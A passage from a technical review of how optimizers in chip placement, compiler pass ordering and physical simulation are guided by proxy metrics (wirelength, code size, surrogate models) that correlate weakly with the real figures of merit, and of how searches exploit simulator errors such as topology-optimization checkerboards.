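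However, an optimizer makes its final choice among layouts with low proxy cost, so the correlation among them affects which design the engineer receives. A fair test would report the correlation for both ranges. The updated study raised the cutoff to 1.0 but did not remove it, and its table of answered criticisms omits the objection to the cutoff.

The updated study also contains data that favor Google's side. To measure random variation, Cheng and colleagues trained AlphaChip nine times on the 7-nanometre Ariane. The costs ranged only from 0.934 to 0.965, but in 31 of the 36 possible pairs the layout with the lower cost also had the better total slack. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.09 in the main correlation study of the same placer and circuit. For ten annealed layouts of Ariane, it was 0.29. Estimates from so few layouts evidently vary a great deal, and neither 0.72 nor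 0.09 is very reliable by itself.

Some of the variation comes from the design flow, which can turn small changes in a layout into large changes in timing. Cheng and colleagues grouped standard cells into clusters using five different random seeds, changed nothing else, and ran simulated annealing on each result. Four of the finished designs had worst slacks between −95 and −104 picoseconds. The fifth had a worst slack of −398 picoseconds, although its proxy cost was only about 2% higher than the others'. No proxy computed at placement could be expected to predict such a jump, so some of the weak correlation may reflect noise in the figure of merit.

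The remaining technical objections concerned the setup. Google uses AlphaChip at 7 nanometres and below, where wiring becomes congested at lower densities, and Goldie and colleagues argued that the cost's weights probably needed adjusting for the older 45-nanometre process. The update partly addresses this by moving to 7 nanometres, but it uses an academic model of such a process and still tests only one circuit. Reweighting the cost would probably not have made it a good predictor of timing, since none of its three terms alone had a rank correlation above 0.15 with either measure of slack.

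Goldie and colleagues' most prominent complaint was that the 2023 study did not pre-train AlphaChip on other chips, which they consider its main advantage. They also said that it used too little computing power and stopped training too early. The update tested the pre-trained model that Google released in August 2024, raised the number of processes gathering experience from 26 to 256, and doubled the training length. These changes answer most of the complaint about how AlphaChip was run. They have less bearing on the proxy, because pre-training helps an optimizer reach a low cost and does not affect whether a low-cost layout makes a good chip. A better optimizer in fact depends more on the quality of its proxy. (The layouts in the updated correlation study came from AlphaChip without pre-training.)

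### Layouts in production chips

Google's best evidence comes from chips it has manufactured. Goldie and colleagues report that 10 AlphaChip layouts went into the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI processors, in August 2020. Another 15 went into the TPU v5p in 2021, 25 into its successor Trillium in 2022, and 7 into the Axion processor in 2024. The chipmaker MediaTek has also announced that it extended the method for its own chips.

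They also describe a blind comparison from May 2020 on 20 blocks of a TPU. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts only by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial placer by 13 to 4 with 3 ties and another by 15 to 1 with 4 ties, and it produced the best layout more often than human experts did. Unlike the correlation studies, this comparison used real blocks in a modern process and judged the layouts on the figure of merit. But outsiders cannot repeat it because the blocks are proprietary and the vendors' licences forbid public comparisons.

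The production record shows that a search guided by this kind of proxy can deliver layouts that experienced engineers accept. It is weaker evidence about how closely the proxy follows the final metrics, because engineers who check those metrics can discard layouts that the proxy overrates. The TPU team had its own reasons to be strict, and Goldie and colleagues say that earning its trust took a long time even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the metrics. A proxy that correlates too weakly with the final metrics to pick the single best layout may still produce a few candidates worth checking. The number of layouts the team rejected is not public.

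### Wirelength and timing in other placers

AlphaChip's cost is only one version of the proxy. Many later placers optimize wirelength alone, and Wang and colleagues built ChiPBench, the benchmark behind the comparison of seven placers on ariane133 mentioned earlier, to test them. It contains 20 circuits and runs every layout through OpenROAD, an open-source design flow. Twelve of the circuits have no macros, so the macro-placement results come from the other eight. Wang and colleagues ran six AI-based placers alongside OpenROAD's own and calculated ordinary (Pearson) correlations, with signs arranged so that a positive value means two metrics improve together:

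| | Routed wirelength | Power | Worst slack | Total slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro wirelength | 0.47 | 0.26 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| HPWL, all components | 0.92 | 0.57 | −0.02 | −0.06 |
| Congestion | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Routed wirelength | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

These figures come from the paper's second version (December 2024). Chen and Han quote −0.08 for macro wirelength and worst slack, possibly from a different version, but both values are close to zero.

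HPWL predicts the real length of the wires very well, but even the real length has a correlation of only 0.14 with worst slack (last row of the table). A better estimate of wirelength would therefore do almost nothing for timing. This is probably because wirelength counts every net equally, while worst slack depends on a single path. A placer can reduce total wirelength by shortening thousands of wires that had time to spare, and still make worst slack worse by lengthening a wire on the critical path.

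Another weakness of macro wirelength is that it ignores the cells. The placer WireMask-EA cut macro wirelength to 65% of the OpenROAD placer's value on average, but its routed wires were 10% longer. MaskPlace, another of the six, had 68% more macro wirelength than OpenROAD's placer but the best average total slack of all seven placers.

The detailed results for ariane133, the 133-macro Ariane, show how short wires and bad timing can go together:

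| Placer | Macro wirelength (millions) | Routed wirelength (millions) | Power (W) | Worst slack (ns) | Total slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDMP | 0.83 | 5.69 | 0.350 | −0.98 | −1,914 |
| OpenROAD's placer | 2.69 | 6.83 | 0.359 | −0.50 | −597 |
| MaskPlace | 4.44 | 7.85 | 0.373 | −0.35 | −245 |

The placer from the earlier example, AutoDMP, which automatically tunes a gradient-based placer, also had the lowest congestion, power and area of the seven. Wang and colleagues trace its poor timing to buffers, small amplifiers that the design flow inserts to speed up signals on long wires. The flow added fewer of them to AutoDMP's layout, which saved area and power but left some signals slow. Path length doesn't explain the poor timing, since AutoDMP's slowest path took longer than that of another placer, ChiPFormer, despite being 25% shorter.

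A correlation near zero means wirelength does not predict timing, not that short wires reliably harm it. On a different ChiPBench circuit, swerv_wrapper, AutoDMP had the second-shortest macro wirelength and the best total slack of the seven placers. Goldie and colleagues also cite AutoDMP's developers, who used a cost similar to AlphaChip's and found that it correlated with final metrics.

*See it to Place it* (Uchendu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence for wirelength as a proxy. It describes VeoPlace, a system in which a vision-language model takes pictures and scores of earlier layouts as input and suggests regions for the macros. A conventional placer then completes the placement. The search uses full-netlist HPWL as its only score. Uchendu and colleagues then ran detailed routing on the results for four circuits, and VeoPlace had the best or joint-best total slack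 on all of them.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because all six methods tied on one of the four circuits and five tied on another. On a third, the best and worst differed by less than 0.2%. The differences were large on the remaining circuit, Ariane-133, where the method with shorter routed wires also had better total slack in 13 of the 15 pairs of methods. But in Wang and colleagues' results for ariane133, the method with shorter wires had worse total slack in 18 of 21 pairs. WireMask-EA had the second-best total slack of the seven methods in their study and the worst of the six in the other.

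Both groups used OpenROAD and a 45-nanometre process, but they compared different sets of placers and may have used different tool versions and settings. The relationship between wirelength and timing may therefore depend on those choices as much as on the circuit, so a correlation found in one study may not hold in another.

### Where the timing information appears

If wirelength doesn't predict timing, an engineer needs to know how much of the design flow to run before trusting the numbers. Chen and Han measured this on ten circuits from ChiPBench. They placed each circuit using 20 different settings of the internal weights in Hier-RTLMP, a placer that follows the logical structure of the design. They ran all 200 layouts through the full flow and recorded timing along the way. Then they used Spearman's rank correlation to calculate how well each earlier measurement predicted the ranking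 of a circuit's layouts by final worst slack.

| Measurement | Average correlation with final worst slack | Lowest and highest circuit | Hours per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPWL | −0.03 | −0.21, 0.14 | under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before clock tree | 0.05 | −0.14, 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Timing after clock tree | 0.38 | −0.31, 0.83 | 0.14 |
| Timing after global routing | 0.86 | 0.78, 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (reference) | | 3.7 |

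Estimating timing before the clock tree was built was hardly better than using wirelength, even though timing is the right kind of quantity to measure. After the clock tree was built, the estimates worked well for some circuits but predicted the wrong direction for others. They became dependable only after global routing, which determines roughly where each wire will run. Running the flow only to that point takes about a twentieth as much computation as running all of it.

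This study design compares only layouts of the same circuit, which is an advantage over pooling results from several circuits. Its main weakness is that all the layouts came from one placer. Twenty settings of a competent placer may also produce layouts of similar quality, so range restriction could again partly explain the near-zero correlation for wirelength. That makes the 0.86 correlation after global routing more convincing, since it appeared in the same layouts.

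Twelve minutes per layout is still far too slow for a method like AlphaChip's, because 100,000 evaluations run one after another would take more than two years. The alternative is to train a surrogate model on a few thousand such measurements.

### Surrogates trained on later stages

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LaMPlace*, took this approach with a surrogate that predicts wirelength, congestion, worst slack and total slack from the distances between macros. For each metric the prediction is

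$$\hat y = \sum_{k}\sum_{i<j} a^{(k)}_{ij}\, r_{ij}^{\,k}, \qquad k \in \{1, 0, -1, -2\},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is the distance between macros *i* and *j*, and a neural network that reads the netlist supplies the coefficients $a^{(k)}_{ij}$. The positive power lets the model penalize macros that are too far apart, and the negative powers let it penalize macros that are too close. The formula is also quick to update when one more macro goes down, so LaMPlace can score every free position on the grid and choose the best one.

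Geng and colleagues trained LaMPlace's predictor on 1,200 layouts of six circuits. Across the layouts in their experiments, its predictions correlated at 0.68 with measured total slack and 0.46 with worst slack. On a circuit called superblue4, LaMPlace moved the macros to the edges and left the middle free for cells, as experienced designers often do. The macro wirelength was about 14 times that of WireMask-EA's layout, so an optimizer that minimized macro wirelength would have preferred WireMask-EA's. But LaMPlace's layout had less than a quarter of the full HPWL and better slack.

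The slack values that LaMPlace learned from were themselves a proxy, because Geng and colleagues calculated them after cell placement but before the clock tree and routing. In Chen and Han's study, timing at that stage had an average correlation of just 0.05 with the final result. Geng and colleagues report that LaMPlace beat their other baselines on ChiPBench's post-routing metrics. But when Uchendu and colleagues ran LaMPlace on their four circuits, its worst slack was poorer than Hier-RTLMP's on every one.

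PPAPlace, Chen and Han's own system, learns from timing after global routing instead. They generated 5,000 layouts of ten circuits and trained a surrogate on every macro's position and on maps of cell density and expected wiring. A gradient-based placer can add the surrogate's predicted slack to its usual wirelength and density objectives. A separate refinement step then moves the macros further in the direction the surrogate predicts will improve timing.

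On five circuits that Chen and Han kept out of training, worst slack improved by an average of 22% and total slack by 51% over Hier-RTLMP. They measured these gains after detailed routing, not with the surrogate, so the figure of merit itself improved. To check whether the choice of training data mattered, they also trained the same model on earlier timing estimates. The model's Kendall rank correlation with worst slack was 0.13 when trained on estimates from before the clock tree was built and 0.31 when trained on measurements from after global routing.

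The average gains may be somewhat optimistic. Three of the five test circuits are closely related to training circuits. The improvements on the other two were 15% and 38%. Chen and Han also chose the weight of the timing objective by trying four values on swerv_wrapper, one of the five test circuits.

The new surrogate can also mislead an optimizer. During refinement of swerv_wrapper, real timing improved for about 20 steps and then worsened, which Chen and Han attribute to the layout leaving the range of the training data. Their safeguard is to keep the layout with the best *predicted* timing, which helps only if predicted timing starts to worsen at about the same point as real timing. The damage here was small, with worst slack, as a fraction of the baseline's, at 0.76 after a run of 30 steps and 0.77 after a run of 50. Relying more heavily on the surrogate during placement did more harm,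 as multiplying the weight of predicted timing by five worsened the same fraction from 0.82 to 0.90.

This is a mild case of an optimizer exploiting errors in a learned model, and PPAPlace's short refinement probably helps keep it mild. The surrogate also ranks layouts less accurately when they come from a placer it wasn't trained on, and its average Spearman correlation drops from 0.77 to 0.61. A team that searched much harder, or used a very different placer, would have reason to measure some of the new layouts after global routing and retrain the surrogate on them. It could also run the full flow on its finalists before choosing one. At 3.7 hours each, ten finalists would take about a day and a half of computing.

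## Compilers: code size and instruction count against running time

Chip designers rely on proxies because a finished layout takes hours to evaluate. A compiler engineer can often time a program in under a second, yet much research on learned compilers rewards small code instead of fast code.

A compiler first translates source code into an intermediate representation (IR), a simplified language that suits any programming language and any processor. An optimizer then improves the IR in a series of steps called passes, and a last stage turns the result into machine instructions. One pass might delete computations whose results the program never uses, and another might replace a function call with a copy of the function's body (inlining). LLVM, the open-source compiler used in all the pass-ordering research below, has well over a hundred passes. It also provides preset sequences of passes: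 -O1, -O2 and -O3 for speed, and -Os and -Oz for small size.

The order of passes matters because one pass can create work for another. Suppose a program calls a function with a setting of zero, and the function contains a long block that runs only when the setting is not zero. The compiler has to keep the block, since other callers may need it. After inlining, however, the setting in the new copy is always zero, and a later pass can delete the block there. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, look for pairs of passes *A* and *B* that work together in this way on a program *P*:

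$$\text{Count}(B(P)) < \text{Count}(P) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Count}(B(A(P))) < \text{Count}(B(P)),$$

where Count is the number of IR instructions. Pass *B* shortens the program by itself, and shortens it further if *A* runs first. Trying every order is out of the question, because there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose a sequence of 45 passes from 124.

A learned policy can choose the whole sequence of passes for a program or make one decision inside a pass, such as whether to inline a particular call. Either way, the compiler's own code makes the change, so a bad choice should only make the program larger or slower. Unusual sequences can expose compiler bugs, though. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Large Language Model Compiler*, searched for the pass lists that gave the smallest code and then tried those lists on 164 programs with built-in tests. Of 1.7 million distinct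 lists, 9.85% caused errors during compilation or when the programs ran. Such testing is essential because a program that has lost code it needs can still score well on size alone.

### Four measures of a program

Researchers use four quantities to judge compiled code. *CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti and colleagues, 2021), a research platform that presents compiler tasks to reinforcement learners, offers three of them as rewards. Cummins, Wasti and colleagues also measured how long each takes to compute.

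| Measure | Requires running the program | Repeatable | Average time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR instruction count | No | Yes, on any machine | 0.4 ms |
| Binary size (bytes of machine code) | No | Yes, for a given type of processor | 98.1 ms |
| Instructions executed | Yes | Nearly | not offered |
| Running time | Yes | No | 614.4 ms |

Code size and instruction count describe the code as written, while running time depends on what happens when it runs. An instruction inside a loop counts once toward the size of the program but may execute a million times.

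Measuring a program's running time takes over a thousand times as long as counting its IR instructions. It also requires a program that can run by itself, with suitable input. CompilerGym includes more than 1.1 million existing programs, but when it came out only 23 of them supported running time as a reward. It can also generate artificial programs, some of which support it. A researcher who wants a large and varied training set therefore has a strong reason to use code size as the reward.

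Deng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *CompilerDream*, explain their choice of IR instruction count in similar terms. Size makes it cheap to build datasets and evaluate results, and small code is useful on embedded hardware. Running times, by contrast, vary with the state of the hardware and operating system, and Deng and colleagues say that repeating the measurement does not remove all of the resulting error. Their reward for pass number *t* is

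$$\text{reward}_t = \frac{I_{t-1} - I_t}{I_0 - I_{\text{Oz}}},$$

where $I_0$ is the original program's instruction count, $I_t$ the count after *t* passes and $I_{\text{Oz}}$ the count that -Oz achieves. If a program starts with 1,000 instructions and -Oz reduces it to 600, a pass that removes 100 earns 0.25, and a sequence that earns more than 1 in total has beaten -Oz. A pass that adds instructions earns a negative reward, even if it would make the program faster.

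### Why smaller code can be slower

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body, which saves the work of calling and returning, but each copy makes the program longer. Loop unrolling also lengthens the program, by repeating the body of a loop several times so that the processor spends less time checking whether the loop has finished. Vectorization replaces several ordinary instructions with one that works on several numbers at once but may take longer than an ordinary instruction.

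A loop that adds up 1,024 numbers shows how these changes affect the different measures. Each iteration takes four instructions: add the next number to the total, move to the next position, check for the end of the list, and jump back. The figures below are illustrative and assume a processor that executes one ordinary instruction per cycle and has a vector instruction that adds eight numbers in two cycles. Instructions and numbers take four bytes each. The processor fetches them from main memory 64 bytes at a time and keeps them in its cache, a small and fast memory. Each fetch takes 100 cycles. At the start, the cache holds the numbers but not the code.

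| Version of the loop | Instructions in the code | Instructions executed | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4 | 4,096 | 4,196 |
| Unrolled four times | 7 | 1,792 | 1,892 |
| Unrolled completely | 1,024 | 1,024 | 7,424 |
| Vectorized | 11 | 519 | 747 |

The plain loop has the smallest code but takes more than five times as long as the vectorized one. An optimizer that minimized code size would still choose the plain loop.

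Counting executed instructions gives a better ranking, but it is badly wrong about the completely unrolled version. That version executes a quarter as many instructions as the plain loop but takes 77% longer, because the processor has to fetch 4,096 bytes of code. An immediate second run would execute the same number of instructions but take only 1,024 cycles, because the code would already be in the cache.

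The data can cause similar delays. If the 1,024 numbers were not in the cache, fetching them would add 6,400 cycles to every version without changing either count. (Real processors hide some of this delay by fetching data early.) Processors also predict which way each branch will go, and lose time when a prediction is wrong. A loop that adds up only the positive numbers in a list may execute the same number of instructions whether the list is sorted or shuffled, but the processor will make many more wrong predictions on the shuffled list.

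### Systems that reward small code

CompilerDream trains a policy inside a learned model of the compiler. With one attempt per program, the policy produced fewer IR instructions than -Oz on six of eight groups of test programs, by up to about 10%.

Meta's LLM Compiler is a family of language models that read IR and suggest a list of passes. Cummins, Seeker and colleagues created its training examples with a search that took 28 billion compilations and over 21,000 CPU-days. The search made binaries 7.1% smaller on average than -Oz did, and the trained model achieved 77% of that improvement without any trial compilations. The researchers optimized size because it simplified data collection, and planned to address running time later. This is understandable given the scale of the search, since at CompilerGym's average of 0.6 seconds, timing each compiled program just once would have taken about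 200,000 CPU-days, assuming all of them could run.

Some researchers also treat the instruction count as a sign of speed. Pan and colleagues call it a performance metric, and their best model reduced it by 8.46% compared with -Oz. Lin, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *AwareCompiler*, write that reducing code size often improves runtime efficiency. They also measured how LLVM's own presets affect the IR instruction count, averaged over seven groups of programs:

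| Preset | Purpose | Reduction in IR instructions |
|---|---|---|
| -O1 | Speed, light optimization | 29.88% |
| -O2 | Speed, moderate optimization | 21.00% |
| -O3 | Speed, heaviest optimization | 12.74% |
| -Oz | Smallest size | 29.98% |

Presets that optimize more aggressively for speed score worse on instruction count. On programs from OpenCV, an image-processing library, -O3 even increased the count by 8.9%. An optimizer guided by this proxy would choose -O1 over -O3, while an engineer who wanted speed would normally choose -O3. The comparison includes no running times, so it shows only that compiler experts accept longer code when they aim for speed, a judgment that could be wrong for particular programs.

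AwareCompiler's smallest version barely improved on the -Oz size preset, reducing the instruction count by 30.03% compared with 29.98%. Its two larger versions did slightly worse than -Oz.

Search methods can optimize running time directly on a small scale. In the CompilerGym experiments, five methods each had an hour per program on the 23 programs that supported timing. The reward was the median of three timings, and the final result was the median of 30. Four methods produced programs 5% to 9% faster than -O3. The fifth, OpenTuner, had a speedup of 0.822, so its programs took about 22% longer than the baseline. Noise in the three timings may have contributed, although the other four methods beat -O3 with the same reward.

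These experiments used a separate search for each measure, so they don't show how fast the size-optimized programs ran. A direct test would compile many versions of the same program, count their instructions and time them, much as Wang and colleagues did for wirelength and slack. No good published study of this kind seems to exist for IR instruction count or binary size. The closest one examines a more sophisticated count that Google uses as a reward.

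### A measured proxy: Google's register-allocation reward

A processor keeps the values it is working on in a small number of registers. When a program needs more values than will fit, the compiler has to move some to memory and load them back later, which slows the program. MLGO, a Google project that builds learned policies into LLVM, includes one that chooses which value to evict.

Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *MLGO*, expected benchmark runs to be too slow and noisy for training, so they planned to use an estimate instead. The estimate that Google adopted is a weighted count of a few types of instruction, mainly those that access memory:

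$$\text{cost} = \sum_b f_b \sum_k w_k\, n_{b,k},$$

where $f_b$ is how often block *b* of the program runs, $n_{b,k}$ is the number of instructions of type *k* in that block, and $w_k$ is the typical delay for that type. The frequencies come from a recorded run. This should follow running time more closely than a plain instruction count, because it takes account of loops and of slow instructions.

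*Cost Modelling for Register Allocation and Beyond* (Grossman, 2023) tested this estimate by randomly changing the eviction decisions, then compiling and timing each version. The estimate correctly predicted whether a version would be faster or slower than a reference point only about 50% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kendall's rank correlation between estimated and measured performance was around 0 on standard benchmarks. Fitting new weights greatly improved the estimate on the programs used for fitting, but the improvement did not carry over to others.

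The test covered only a few small benchmarks, and random changes to one part of the register allocator may change speed only slightly. When versions run at nearly the same speed, timing noise can hide a real relationship. The result is still poor for a quantity Google was using to train a production policy.

That policy nevertheless increased the number of queries handled per second by 0.3% to 1.5% on a set of large data-center applications, and the improvement lasted for months, according to Google Research's *MLGO*. One explanation is that a reward with a little information can still train a useful policy when the policy makes very many decisions. Selection probably helped too, as it may have for AlphaChip. Brevdo, Li and colleagues (2021), in *[RFC] MLGO Regalloc*, describe the applications as selected, and engineers can measure queries per second before they adopt a policy.

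A weak reward makes training less dependable. In the 2024 discussion *How do I use the MLGO RegAlloc model in my llvm build?*, Manish Kausik H asked how to obtain the register-allocation policy. Mircea Trofin, one of MLGO's developers, replied that results from retraining it might vary because the reward signal "isn't great".

### Predicting cycles instead of counting instructions

Static throughput predictors could replace the weighted count. They estimate how many cycles a basic block (a run of instructions with no branches into or out of the middle) will take. Some use a hand-built model of the processor, and others learn from measurements. Unlike a weighted count, they can account for instruction order and which instructions the processor can execute at the same time. Grossman (2024), in *How expensive is it?*, describes a dataset of about 1.5 billion basic blocks for developing learned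 predictors.

In Grossman's 2023 test, multiplying each block's predicted cycles by its frequency reduced the percentage error by up to half and correctly predicted the direction of a change more often. But it was no better than the weighted count at ranking versions correctly. This seriously limits its use in an optimizer, which needs to know which of two candidates is faster more than it needs an accurate time for either.

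Both methods assume ideal conditions, with all data in the cache and no time lost between blocks. Grossman notes that such conditions are rare and that departing from them can change results by several orders of magnitude. Shah (2024) writes in *Better Performance Models for MLGO Training* that the weighted count works fairly well for register allocation but is generally inaccurate.

Grossman (2025), in *Accurate Runtime Performance Estimation for Predictably Training ML Guided Register Eviction Policies*, replaces block frequencies with the full sequence of basic blocks that a program executes, recorded in a single run. For each new version of the program, the evaluator replays this sequence with the new instructions to estimate the total number of cycles without running that version. This works only if the compiler has not rearranged the blocks, so Grossman had to switch off three passes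 and one option of a fourth during training.

Grossman compared predicted with actual speedups on *opt*, LLVM's optimizer, and concluded that the model is predictive for real applications. The predictions were off by a large constant, which does not affect the ranking. A policy trained on these predictions for about a week, using 1,600 processor threads, made *opt* 0.5% faster than an already heavily optimized version. A later policy, trained on a single workload, increased queries per second by 0.32% in an internal search application and reduced processor cycles on one of its workloads by 0.75%. Both figures were well outside their margins of error.

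These improvements are no larger than those from the old reward, but the applications and baselines may differ, so the comparison is weak evidence about which reward is better. Agreement between predicted and actual speedups is stronger evidence because it tests the proxy itself, not just one policy trained on it.

### Program length in AlphaDev

AlphaDev is a DeepMind system that writes short programs directly in machine instructions. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues used it to find new ways of sorting a few numbers, a task that larger sorting programs perform repeatedly. The reward combined correctness on test inputs with either program length or measured running time.

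Mankowitz and colleagues used program length as the objective for programs that sort exactly three, four or five numbers. The best versions of these have no branches, so every instruction executes exactly once and there are no branch mispredictions. They found that length and latency are correlated in this case. AlphaDev's program for three numbers has 17 instructions, compared with 18 for the best human version, and an exhaustive search showed that no shorter one exists. Its program for five numbers has 42, compared with 46 for the best human version.

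The shortest program was not always the most efficient. Engineers based the routine for sorting five numbers in LLVM's standard C++ library on a 43-instruction version, because its C++ translation was more efficient than that of the 42-instruction version.

Programs that accept lists of varying length need branches, so their total length includes instructions that a given input never reaches. For programs that sort up to four or up to five numbers, Mankowitz and colleagues found no correlation between program length and latency. They therefore measured latency directly, using the fifth percentile of many timings and assuming that most disturbances slow a program down.

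| Program | Reduction in length when AlphaDev optimized length | Reduction in latency when AlphaDev optimized latency |
|---|---|---|
| Sort up to 3 numbers | 36% | 3.9% |
| Sort up to 4 numbers | 44% | 5.3% |
| Sort up to 5 numbers | 45% | 5.8% |

Both columns use human-written programs as the baseline, but they come from separate searches, so they don't show how fast the shortest programs were. The results still show that a 44% reduction in length would be a very poor guide to the expected speedup.

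Mankowitz and colleagues tested length as a proxy more directly in a second experiment. They ran a random search that minimized length, timed all the correct programs it found, and kept the fastest. For programs without branches, this matched AlphaDev when the search started from a nearly optimal program. For programs with branches, AlphaDev optimized latency and found faster ones. The two methods also explore differently, so the reward may not explain the whole difference in speed.

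AlphaDev could afford to optimize latency because it learned to predict it, and needed to time fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated.

### Executed instructions as a reward for code-writing models

Language models that write whole programs also choose the algorithm, which can change the amount of work by a factor of ten or more. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*, train such a model with a reward based on the number of instructions the processor executes. They prefer instruction count to elapsed time because it is less sensitive to disturbances such as the operating system switching between tasks.

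For each problem, the model writes several programs. A program that fails a test scores 0, and one with formatting errors scores less. The programs that pass are compared by $C = -\log N$, where *N* is the number of instructions executed. The one with the highest count scores 1, and the one with the lowest scores

$$\min\left(2,\; 1 + C_{\max} - C_{\min}\right),$$

with the others in between. Suppose three correct programs execute 1, 2 and 4 million instructions. Using natural logarithms, they score 2, 1.5 and 1. If there are only two correct programs and they execute 1 and 1.1 million, they score about 1.1 and 1. Small differences, which are more likely to be misleading, therefore have little effect on training.

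The full method, which first trains the model for correctness, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average efficiency score on two benchmarks from 76.2 to 83.9 and its share of correct programs from 77.4% to 87.6%. Training for efficiency alone was harmful in a separate experiment, in which Feng and colleagues trained the model on pairs of programs that contrasted either correct with incorrect code or fast with slow code. With only fast-and-slow pairs, 74.7% of the model's programs on one benchmark were correct, compared with 87.2% with only correct-and-incorrect pairs, and the two efficiency scores were almost the same.

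The number of executed instructions is probably a better proxy for running time here than in compiler research. If one program compares every pair of items in a long list and another sorts the list first, the second will usually execute fewer instructions and run faster, regardless of cache behavior. In register allocation, the improvements at stake are around half a percent, which a few extra cache misses can easily outweigh.

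### Where size is the figure of merit

For some software, small code is the goal. Wang and O'Boyle (2018), in *Machine Learning in Compiler Optimisation*, note that better code usually means faster code but can also mean smaller code or lower power consumption. Trofin, in *ML Guided Optimizations ('MLGO')*, lists three places where Google uses learned inlining to reduce size: Chrome on Android phones, the Fuchsia operating system, and cloud software that must fit in a fixed-size boot partition. In the last case, size is a constraint rather than a goal, so savings beyond what is needed to fit may have little value.

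MLGO's inlining policy looks at 11 numbers that describe a function call and its surroundings, and decides whether to inline it. Ideally its reward for inlining a call would be

$$S(\text{caller before}) - S(\text{caller after}) + S(\text{function, if deleted}),$$

where *S* is size in machine code. Suppose that inlining a 60-byte function makes its caller grow from 200 bytes to 240. If no other code calls the function, the compiler can delete it and save 20 bytes overall. Otherwise the program grows by 40 bytes. The compiler doesn't know these sizes while it is still working on the IR, so Trofin and colleagues compile each file to the end and reward the policy for the total reduction in binary size. This makes training slower, but the optimizer is working on the figure of merit itself.

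The policy made a large search application 3.7% to 5.9% smaller than -Oz did, depending on the training method. It also reduced the size of other programs, and of new versions of the same programs four months later, though sometimes by less. *Machine Learning Guided Optimizations (MLGO) in LLVM* (Doerfert, Hosek and colleagues, 2022) reports savings of up to 20% in Google's own use.

IR instruction count is still a proxy in these cases, because one IR instruction may become several machine instructions or none. A team that needs to save bytes would do better to reward binary size, which takes about a tenth of a second to compute and is just as repeatable on a given type of processor. The team would also have reason to check speed before release, since phone users want apps that are both small and responsive.

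*Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) used the same optimizer, AlphaEvolve, to write LLVM's inlining rules in C++ for both goals. When the score was binary size, the evolved rules made more than ten production applications 8.79% smaller on average, slightly better than the 8.52% from MLGO's neural network. They were also about 15 times shorter than the hand-written rules. When the score was the measured speed of Clang, LLVM's C and C++ compiler, the first rules made Clang 33% slower than the hand-written rules did, and the final ones made it 0.2% slower. A similar attempt at register allocation ended 0.15% behind.

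Chen and colleagues describe code size as an unambiguous reward and speed in data centers as hard to model, which may explain part of the difference. Engineers have also spent many years tuning LLVM's rules for speed, so there may have been less room to improve it.

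## Simulators: designs that exploit numerical error

The chip and compiler proxies in the last two sections mostly measured the wrong quantity accurately. A physical simulator is meant to calculate the right quantity, such as the stiffness of a bracket or the drag of a wing, but it does so approximately, and an optimizer may settle on designs for which the approximation is badly wrong.

Most of the evidence comes from case reports. These show that exploits happen, and often exactly how, but they don't show how common exploits are, because nobody counts the searches that went normally. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) chose the 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search on computers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* from 90 submissions, as a "greatest hits" collection. Absurd results are also the easiest to notice. A fault that made a design look 5% better than it was could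 easily go unnoticed and so never reach such a collection.

### Checkerboards in topology optimization

Topology optimization decides where a part should have material and where it should have holes. The engineer fixes the loads, the supports and the amount of material, and the program divides the available space into small cells called finite elements. It then usually minimizes compliance, which measures how far the part gives way under load. Sigmund and Petersson (1998), in *Numerical instabilities in topology optimization*, write the problem as

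$$\min_{\rho} f(\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i v_i \le V^*, \qquad \rho_i = 0 \text{ or } 1,$$

where $\rho_i$ is the density of cell *i*, $v_i$ its volume and $V^*$ the total material allowed. Searching through every pattern of zeros and ones is impractical for large parts. A popular method therefore permits intermediate densities but makes them uneconomical, by giving a cell of density $\rho$ only $\rho^p$ times the stiffness of solid material. With *p* = 3, a common choice, a half-dense cell uses half the material and has one eighth of the stiffness.

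Programs of this kind tend to fill parts of a design with alternating solid and empty cells, like a chessboard. As Sigmund and Petersson recount, Díaz and Sigmund showed in 1995 that this pattern came from the simulator, which gives checkerboards an artificially high stiffness. Engineers had at first believed the pattern was some sort of optimal microstructure.

For the simplest square element, the simulator calculates movement only at the four corners and interpolates the rest. Two solid cells that touch diagonally share a corner, and the simulator transmits force through that corner as if it were a joint. If a load stretches the whole checkerboard evenly, the two solid cells at each corner pull with equal and opposite forces, so the forces balance with each solid cell carrying as much stress as it would in a solid block. Half of the cells carry load, so the simulated checkerboard is half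 as stiff as solid material in every direction. Parallel bars made from the same amount of material really are half as stiff along their length, but they offer almost no resistance across it. In a real checkerboard, the solid squares would meet at points with no width and could carry practically no load.

For the same amount of material, the simulator calculates a stiffness of 0.5 for a checkerboard and 0.125 for an even spread of half-dense cells, so the optimizer picks the checkerboard.

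A finer mesh does not prevent checkerboards, because the optimizer also sets the density of every new cell and can produce a finer checkerboard with the same false stiffness. Refinement also exposes a separate difficulty. Making more and smaller holes, while keeping the amount of material the same, generally does improve a structure, so the original optimization problem often has no best solution. In one of Sigmund and Petersson's examples, going from 600 elements to 5,400 produced a much more detailed structure rather than the same structure at higher resolution. This difficulty comes from the optimization problem, not the simulator, and resolving it requires an extra constraint, such as a limit on the total length of the structure's edges.

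Elements with eight or nine nodes mostly prevent checkerboards, but they take substantially more computing time. With the $\rho^p$ rule, they prevent checkerboards only if *p* is small enough (below 2.29 in one example).

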